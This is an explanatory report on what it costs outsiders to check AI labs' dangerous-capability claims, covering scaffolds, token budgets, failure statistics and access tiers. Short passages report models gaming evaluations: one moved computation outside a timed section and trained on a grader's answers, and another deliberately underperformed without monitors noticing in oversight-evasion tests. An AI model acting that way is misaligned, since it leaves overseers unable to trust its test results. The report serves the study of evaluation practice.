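# Independent replication of AI labs' dangerous-capability claims: cost and feasibility

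## What a dangerous-capability claim says and what counts as checking it

A dangerous-capability claim is a public statement by an AI company, or lab, that one of its models can, or cannot, do something that could cause serious harm. Labs make most of these claims in blog posts and in system cards, the long technical documents they publish alongside a new model. The claims mainly concern three areas: cybersecurity, where a model might break into computer systems; biology and chemistry, where it might help someone make a weapon; and autonomy, where it works unsupervised for long stretches. Within autonomy, labs pay most attention to AI research, because a model that speeds up AI research would make the other dangers arrive sooner too.

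Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on April 7, 2026, contains claims of all these kinds. On cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote that the model can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On biology, it judged that the model does not significantly help expert-backed teams build novel weapons, but was unsure whether it significantly helps people with basic training make known ones. On autonomy, it concluded that the model could not yet dramatically accelerate AI research, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

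These judgments matter because labs have tied decisions to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Safeguards against misuse are the refusals, filters and account checks that block dangerous requests in the public product. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

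OpenAI went through this sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, OpenAI was making a stronger claim. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model as Critical and describes delays to parts of its development and release. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with the extra protections listed in its *Safety overview* (2026).

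The link between claim and decision is looser at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyber capabilities. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking ability, but said the decision did not stem from the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies with similar frameworks, and traces parts of the law in California, New York and the European Union back to them. So a lab's assessment of its own model can settle who gets to use it and under what restrictions. If the lab overstates the model's abilities, it can keep a useful tool from defenders, and if it misses a dangerous ability, it can put a dangerous model on sale.

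### A score belongs to the whole setup

A capability score depends on the software a model works in, how long it works and how many tries it gets, although headlines attribute the score to the model alone. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup for Anthropic's bug hunt. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, ran Anthropic's coding agent with Mythos Preview inside it, and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote either a bug report with a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing. Beforehand, the model had ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, so that the search could start with the most promising files. Afterwards, another copy of the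 model reviewed each report and filtered out the trivial ones.

The scaffold is all of this surrounding software, including its tools, instructions and repeated tries. An attempt is one complete try from a fresh start. Anthropic made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. Elicitation means adjusting all these things until the model performs as well as it can.

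The scaffold, meaning the software around a model, can greatly change the model's test score. In one of Anthropic's AI-research tests, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup as equal to forty. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just under the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well past the forty-hour mark. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, so comparing that result with Opus 4.6's experimental-scaffold result would wrongly rank the older model higher.

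The other ingredients also affect results. Outside testers tried an early version of Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, and its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so Anthropic calls their results lower bounds. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training) and a version with its safeguards removed, then reported the highest score. OpenAI notes that its exploit-writing results for Astra reflect a special access program called Daybreak Blue, not the default product. A customer who repeated those tests through an ordinary account could therefore get a lower score even if OpenAI's reported score was correct.

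### "Can", "cannot" and "only this model can"

The evidence needed depends on how the claim is worded. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but not that it does so reliably, which is a claim about a rate. Carlini and colleagues favor zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, because a model cannot have memorized the answer from its training data. Checking that a success is genuine also means looking at how the model achieved it. Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed section in a test of training speed, and it trained on the grader's own answers in a forecasting test. Anthropic excluded those trials. The amount of human help is also part of the claim. An outside company had already shown Opus 4.6 exploiting one of the FreeBSD flaws in Anthropic's announcement, but with a person guiding it.

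A claim that a model cannot do a task is much harder to check than a claim that it can, and no number of failures proves it. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* reasonably consistent with the failures, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and a hundred with 3%. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance of at least one.

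That arithmetic also overstates what a test shows, since it holds only for the setup tested, and a better scaffold changes *p*. OpenAI's framework treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in the real world. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to establish an upper bound. Both points seem right. Tests by themselves give lower bounds, and establishing an upper bound also requires an argument, such as that the model, under strong elicitation, fails at easier tasks that the dangerous one would require.

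Anthropic used to argue this way about AI research. Its test suite consisted of tasks that a model would probably have to master before it could speed up research substantially, so failing them was evidence that a model could not. Mythos Preview and the models just before it did so well that Anthropic says the suite no longer provides evidence that models fall short. Anthropic instead based its conclusion that Mythos Preview could not speed up research that much mainly on its experience of using the model in daily work. It also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on the scaffold. The conclusion may be right, but outsiders have very little evidence they can check.

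A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI set out to provoke this behavior, so the finding does not show that Astra holds back in ordinary tests, but it does make a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

"Only this model can" is a claim about other models, so checking it requires comparison models, each with a scaffold and budget as good as the original's. Labs often imply this claim without stating it, so the exact wording matters. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview's leap was chiefly in exploit development, which means building a working attack from a flaw. They did not present finding flaws as unique to Mythos Preview, and wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked.

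### Four kinds of check

Outsiders can respond to a claim in four ways, and each settles a different question.

| Check | Question | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Does the published evidence support the claim? | The lab's documents |
| Rerun | Does the lab's result come out again? | The same model version, tasks, scaffold and budget |
| Reproduction on another model | Does the result depend on this particular model? | The tasks and another model, usually a public one |
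| Independent test | Does the capability appear on tasks that the lab did not choose? | Access to the model, new tasks and people able to judge the results |

Reading the record is the cheapest check, and it gets too little credit. For example, the most quoted number in the Mythos Preview material is 181, the number of times Carlini and colleagues report that the model turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the target was an imitation of one part of the browser, without the sandbox and other defenses that protect a real user. Anthropic also discloses that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When the company removed them, Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the older models, and across both versions of the test it used four distinct bugs. The 181 exploits are therefore good evidence that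 the model is reliable at this job, but much weaker evidence that it can break many different things, or that it can break Firefox as people run it.

Only a rerun directly checks the lab's own score. Labs need reruns too. While preparing the system card, Anthropic discovered that its grader for Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, had marked some correct answers wrong, and that its software for the AI-research tests had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could process at once. But a rerun has every weakness of the original test. If the tasks are too easy, or the answers have leaked into the training data, the rerun will produce the same misleading score.

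Trying to reproduce a finding on another model avoids the access problem, but it answers a different question. Vidoc Security, which sells AI security tools, reports in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* that it gave some of Anthropic's published cases to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs. This is evidence that Mythos Preview is not the only model that can find such a flaw, though Anthropic had not quite claimed that it was. The company did not attempt the full exploit, so the result does not test Anthropic's claim about exploits. If the public models had failed, that would not have refuted Anthropic's claims either.

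An independent test can support or narrow the underlying claim without checking the lab's figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to Mythos Preview, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the model succeeded at the institute's expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. The targets had almost no defenses, so the result confirms considerable skill but provides little evidence about how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

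### What an outsider could inspect on April 7, 2026

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that Mythos Preview had uncovered thousands of high-severity flaws, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations. Vidoc Security separates the evidence into three layers: named and patched bugs, benchmark scores, and a large body of undisclosed findings.

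Outsiders could inspect the named bugs most easily. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that gave an attacker complete control of certain file servers. Anyone who reads the programming language C could confirm the FreeBSD flaw from the source code, where the server copied up to 400 bytes of data from a stranger into a space with room for 96. Carlini and colleagues also explained step by step how the exploit worked. The code shows that the flaw was real and old, but outsiders had only Anthropic's word that a model found it unaided. The announcement's other headline example, a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, was harder to check because Anthropic withheld most of the technical detail on its new Linux exploits.

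The Cybench and CyberGym benchmarks are public, but only people with access to Mythos Preview could try to reproduce its scores on them. Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it was given, from a full set of 40, in each of ten trials. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that involve rediscovering known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was also public, so a researcher with enough money could have tried to reproduce its score.

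The most alarming part of the announcement rested on undisclosed findings, and outsiders could inspect almost none of them. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had not yet been patched, which is a good reason to withhold the details. Anthropic instead published cryptographic commitments, short codes that would let it prove later that it had held certain files on that date. Carlini and colleagues concede that the codes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Anthropic also published only fifteen commitments, although it claimed thousands of findings.

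Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. From this sample, Anthropic projected over a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. Anthropic said its practice was to send the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers first. If the 198 came through that queue, they were not a random sample, and the agreement rate may not hold for the rest. In a May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

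## What a check costs in tokens, attempts and money

Reading a lab's documents costs only the reader's time. The other kinds of check involve running a model, and an outsider can estimate the bill in advance:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + setup + grading + expert review

The number of tasks a check needs depends on the claim. One task is enough to test whether a model can find a particular flaw, but testing how often it solves hacking challenges takes dozens.

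Each task also needs several attempts, because the same model in the same scaffold often succeeds once and fails the next time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports on repeated runs of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Across four tasks, 42% of the setups finished in some runs but not in others. Even among genuine attempts, differences between setups explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from rerunning the same setup. An outsider who runs each task once and scores below the lab may have been unlucky.

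An agent rereads its instructions and much of its earlier work at every step, so a long attempt can use millions of tokens even if the model writes far less. Prices per token vary widely between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) listed Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. Providers usually discount text the model has just read, so long attempts tend to cost less than list prices imply.

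The last three terms are mostly labor costs. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for the job. Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check for success, as in capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Bug reports take more work to grade. Carlini and colleagues hired security contractors to validate each one by hand before it went to the software's maintainers. Trials of whether AI helps people with laboratory work also require paying for participants and laboratory time.

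Failed tasks need review too, because a tester who doesn't read the logs can mistake a broken setup for a weak model. On three of their benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had run into a problem such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

### How long an attempt has to be

Until late 2025, testers lost little by keeping attempts short. Models lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost of a failed attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this has changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, each ran part of their own private collection of hacking tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also condensed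 the history of each attempt as it grew, so that the model could keep working when the full history was too long to process at once.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

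Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. The next 11 points would take two more doublings, to 200 million tokens per attempt. The pattern must end by the time the model solves 100% of tasks, but while it holds, each further point takes more tokens than the one before.

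Single attempts were still cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easy challenges, up to $20 for most of the hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. The total becomes expensive because a check involves many tasks and repeated attempts.

Irregular proposes that testers use cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to help choose a budget. Cost per success is very high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests the budget with the lowest cost per success as a guide to how much to spend. That seems right for estimating what an attacker would pay, but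 it is less suitable for testing a claim that a model cannot do something, because expensive successes at larger budgets also count against that claim.

AISI acknowledges that the study has limits. The samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to measure true success rates precisely. AISI also could not tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, and all the tasks involved hacking.

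McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them from AISI, then looked at other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them, the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five, only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the much larger one that the researchers allowed. The gains are averages across models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

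| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
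| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Longer attempts clearly helped in mathematics and on the expert questions, although the mathematics figure rests on only twelve tasks and varied a lot. They hardly helped with medical advice, even at more than 600 times the usual budget. The negligible gain on TerminalBench may understate the benefit of longer attempts, because the tested budget was only slightly above the top of the usual range and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

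McFadyen and colleagues also reanalyzed AISI's results on two hacking tests. The larger has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had leveled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps. So even budgets that most testers would consider extravagant often give only a lower bound on a model's hacking ability. Bigger budgets also raise estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

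In these results, newer models outperformed older ones mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and the differences often became clearer at large budgets. A restricted model and its public rival may therefore look more alike than they are if an outsider gives the rival a small budget and compares the two on easy tasks.

A tester with a fixed budget must choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting each benchmark's full token budget among ten attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share solved rose from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose only from 67% to 70%, and splitting began to help only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. For work with many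 dependent steps, which includes most serious hacking, it therefore makes sense to make attempts long enough before adding more.

Letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. But two testers who both report "one attempt" may have given the model very different chances to succeed.

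Outsiders often can't find out how many tokens and attempts a lab allowed a model. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the five benchmarks, including system cards, papers and leaderboards. They found that 69% didn't report a token budget, 93% didn't report a cost limit, and 56% didn't report the number of attempts per task. Without these figures, nobody outside the lab can fill in the formula for a rerun.

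### What testers have paid

Some checks of hacking ability are now very cheap. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran 39 Cybench challenges three times each and spent at most $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94% for $42 in total, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76% for $95, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86% for $49. A graduate student could pay these totals, though they leave out servers and the time of anyone reviewing the results.

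A small bill can also mean that the model's skill was never tested. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so it scored zero and the run cost $1.64. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and scored 9%. Kassianik and colleagues rightly treat Fable's score as a result of the filter, not as evidence that the model lacks the skill. A larger budget would not have helped them, because they needed permission to test the model without the filter.

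Longer attempts cost considerably more. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost $3,550 per model. If every attempt cost the $60 maximum, the total would be $21,300.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts to test agents, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The average attempt cost less than $2. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that a statistically credible version, with eight repeats, would cost about $320,000. It supports the need for repeats with a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

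But someone checking one claim doesn't need to pay $320,000 for a whole leaderboard. The $40,000 spread over 81 model-benchmark pairings is about $500 each, or $4,000 with eight repeats. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives an even lower figure, a median of roughly $800 in model fees to run one agent on eight benchmarks. Some pairings cost much more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports spending more than $2,200 on one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a programming benchmark, with the most expensive of three models. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

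The choice of scaffold can affect the cost as much as the choice of model. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison by a project called Exgentic, in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent setups. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 for a combination of model and scaffold that scored 40%, and $171 for another that scored 42%.

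A more recent case shows how guessing the wrong scaffold can mislead an outsider. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that don't test anything dangerous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score with the standard scaffold was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. With a scaffold that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. If OpenAI had published the higher score without naming the scaffold, an outsider using the standard one could have spent about $7,000 more and wrongly concluded that the claim was inflated.

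Tests of whether a model can do AI research are among the most expensive, because the model has to run experiments and someone has to grade a lot of work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI built it partly to measure the kind of autonomy that its safety framework tracks. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with the o1 model cost about $400, so one attempt at all 20 cost about $8,000.

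A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used another model as the judge, at $66 per paper. Its verdicts matched human ones fairly well, scoring 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed successes and false ones. A stronger judge scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. The judge also needed a detailed marking scheme for each paper, which took several weeks to write with help from one of the paper's original authors. Anyone who reuses PaperBench can use the existing schemes, but a team that wants new tasks, which the lab can't have trained on, has to write new ones.

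Hugging Face puts one full PaperBench evaluation at about $9,500, including the judge, and a comparison of six models with three runs each at more than $150,000. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. This halves the cost of the attempts, but the scores correlate only weakly with those of the full test. *ResearchGym* (2026), a smaller benchmark of AI research, costs a little over $300 in model fees and about $360 in computing time.

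Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical skill. That is plausible for PaperBench, but not for Cybench, which costs under $100. The usual ways of saving money are also poorly suited to checking dangerous-capability claims. Hugging Face reports that testers can cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only tasks that models have solved 30% to 70% of the time. This preserves the ranking of the models but removes the tasks that almost no model can do, which matter most for a claim about a new danger.

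### Why refuting costs more than confirming

The formula for *n* straight failures at a success rate of *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the price of a refutation. Suppose a lab claims a particular rate and an outsider sees only failures. To reject the claim at the usual 95% level of confidence, the outsider needs enough failures that such a run would happen at most 5% of the time if the claim were true:

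(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05. Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Rounding up gives the numbers below. The costs use AISI's average of $10 per attempt and, for comparison, $20.

| Claimed success rate | Straight failures needed | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
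| 30% | 9 | $90 | $180 |
| 10% | 29 | $290 | $580 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 | $5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 | $59,900 |

The $20 figure comes from Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, where about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding such a flaw should therefore include the other runs.

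If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, an outsider would need 2,995 failed runs to reject the claim. Those runs would cost about $60,000, three times what Anthropic spent on the original search. The rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, because Carlini and colleagues describe one successful run but do not report a rate. Even if exactly one of a thousand runs succeeded, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about one in 180 to one in 40,000. A refutation would then cost between about $11,000 and $2.4 million.

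Anthropic also told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, so the thousand runs were not repeated attempts at the same task. The flaw may be much easier to find for a model that starts in the right file. An outsider who already knows the file could run a far cheaper test, but it would test a weaker claim, since part of the original achievement was knowing where to look.

The price also depends on what counts as success. The same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. If the claim is that, say, 3% of runs find some flaw in OpenBSD, 99 runs that all fail would be enough to reject it, at a cost of about $2,000. This broader claim is arguably also more important, since an attacker rarely cares which flaw gets them in. But someone has to judge whether each new finding is real and serious.

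Confirming a claim is cheaper than refuting it because the tester can stop at the first genuine success. With a success rate of *p*, this takes 1/*p* attempts on average, or a thousand in the OpenBSD example, for about $20,000. Half the testers would succeed within 693 attempts, for about $14,000. A tester trying to refute the claim has to pay for all 2,995 attempts. For any small *p*, refutation costs about three times as much as the average confirmation.

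In practice the gap is often wider. One working exploit proves that a model can write it, and other people can check the exploit without running the model. If a model succeeds reliably, confirmation takes very few attempts even when the task is hard. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the institute's toughest simulated network in every completed run, so one completed run of either model would have been enough to show that it could. But when a model fails, people can always object that the tester did something wrong.

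If the lab's true success rate is 1% but the outsider's weaker scaffold cuts it to 0.5%, the outsider has a 22% chance of seeing 299 straight failures and wrongly rejecting a true claim. If the outsider also caps each attempt at 10 million tokens and the task takes 30 million, no number of attempts will produce a success.

Failure to replicate a result on a small budget is almost no evidence against it. For $1,000, an outsider could make 50 attempts like the OpenBSD ones. If the true success rate were one in a thousand, all 50 would fail 95% of the time. Someone who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should still give it a 49% chance after those 50 failures, but only about 5% after 2,995 failures. A headline that researchers "could not replicate" a lab's result could describe either case, and readers can tell which only if they know the number and length of the attempts.

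### How fast prices fall

These costs date quickly because the price of a given level of ability is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for the best-value models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives about the same range. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five per year.

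At these rates, the $60,000 refutation would cost between $6,000 and $12,000 a year later, and perhaps as little as $600 after two years. Epoch AI cautions that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

Most of the savings come from switching to a newer or smaller model, which doesn't test the original claim. If that model finds the OpenBSD flaw, we learn that AI can now do so cheaply, but not that Mythos Preview did so in April 2026, and a failure would tell us nothing about Mythos Preview either. Rerunning the original model becomes cheaper only when its provider cuts the price. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. But they also found that some providers change a model without notice while keeping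 its name, so a tester who waits for a discount may end up testing a different model.

The newest models are getting more expensive to test. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or went up. Labs make their most serious claims about these models, and they act on those claims quickly. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Even if prices fall tenfold per year, waiting 27 days makes a check only about 16% cheaper.

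## Who can get access, and to what

A tester with enough money may still be unable to check a claim, because the lab decides who can use its model and in what form. Labs sort outsiders into access tiers, which determine which version of a model they get, whether its safeguards are on, and what the lab tells them about it. The table lists the main tiers as of late 2026.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they can test | Safeguards | Publishing results |
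|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Anyone with the hardware | The whole model, including its internals | Removable | No lab approval needed |
| Public products | Paying customers | Current released versions | On | Outsiders publish without the lab's involvement |
| Vetted security programs | Approved professionals and organizations | Released models and some specialized cyber models | Reduced | No rule in OpenAI's program overview |
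| Project Glasswing | Organizations that Anthropic selects | Mythos models | Off for cybersecurity | No terms in Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5 |
| Pre-release testing | Government institutes and evaluators that the lab invites | Unreleased versions | Sometimes off | By agreement with the lab |

### From open weights to invited testers

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers that training produces. A tester can run it as often as the hardware allows, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep the same version for years. This access would be ideal for checking labs' claims, but the labs making the most alarming claims don't release the parameters of their best models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank's briefing on Anthropic's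 April announcement, cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. So open-weight models are mostly useful for finding out whether a lab's result depends on its own model.

Anyone who pays can use the public products, but these are restricted for dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

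Vetted programs loosen those safeguards for people who do such work for a living. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two levels. According to OpenAI's overview, adults can apply for Daybreak Blue as individuals if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Only approved organizations can get Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-6 Sol, but leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. Red reduces them on Astra too and adds specialized cybersecurity models, although the strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. An independent researcher therefore can't apply to test Astra's hacking ability with reduced safeguards, even though Astra is the model OpenAI rated Critical.

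The exploit-writing scores that OpenAI published for Astra in September came from Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI said then that outside Blue users would get advanced cyber access later, and it was still working on this in November. Anyone who got Blue access to repeat those tests would therefore have used a more restricted Astra than OpenAI did. Approved users can also test the restricted version by accident, because Daybreak is off until they enable it.

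OpenAI limits Daybreak to authorized defensive work on systems that users own or have permission to test. Running a hacking benchmark on the tester's own servers would probably qualify, but OpenAI does not list checking its claims as a permitted use.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. All three include Mythos 5.1 and later models, with fewer blocks than the public products. *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, lists three ways to get access to Mythos 5.2, which was released in November: this program, a similar one for life sciences, and an enterprise product called Claude Security. Journalists and policy researchers don't fit easily into any of these.

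Project Glasswing is more selective. Anthropic invited a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations, and committed $100 million in usage credits. IAPS points out that the full membership is not public and that the program seemed to leave out major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic expanded the program from about 50 organizations in June.

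Glasswing members can usefully check whether the bugs in their own software are real. But they joined to fix software, and they look for flaws where they need to rather than running controlled tests. They also receive credits from the company whose claims they would be confirming.

Pre-release testers can have the best access, but only if the lab invites them. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how much to involve them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one lab 25% for third-party replication because the lab promised to work with outsiders only where it judged this necessary and never committed to having anyone replicate its tests.

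Evaluators can set their own terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, asks labs for versions without safety filters or safety training, and its public report states whether its access was inadequate. Labs see each report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavorable. METR, which mainly tests autonomy, accepts free access and tokens from labs but relies on donations for funding. Such terms make the results more credible, but a lab can still choose a less demanding evaluator.

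### How safeguards distort a score

A refused task and a failed task both score zero. When Kassianik and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on hacking challenges, it refused every attempt, so the cause was obvious. Partial blocking is harder to notice. OpenAI warns that its monitors may stop legitimate work by mistake, including long-running agent tasks. Someone using Astra through the API would see the task stop, which could cut off the long attempts that matter most for hacking tests.

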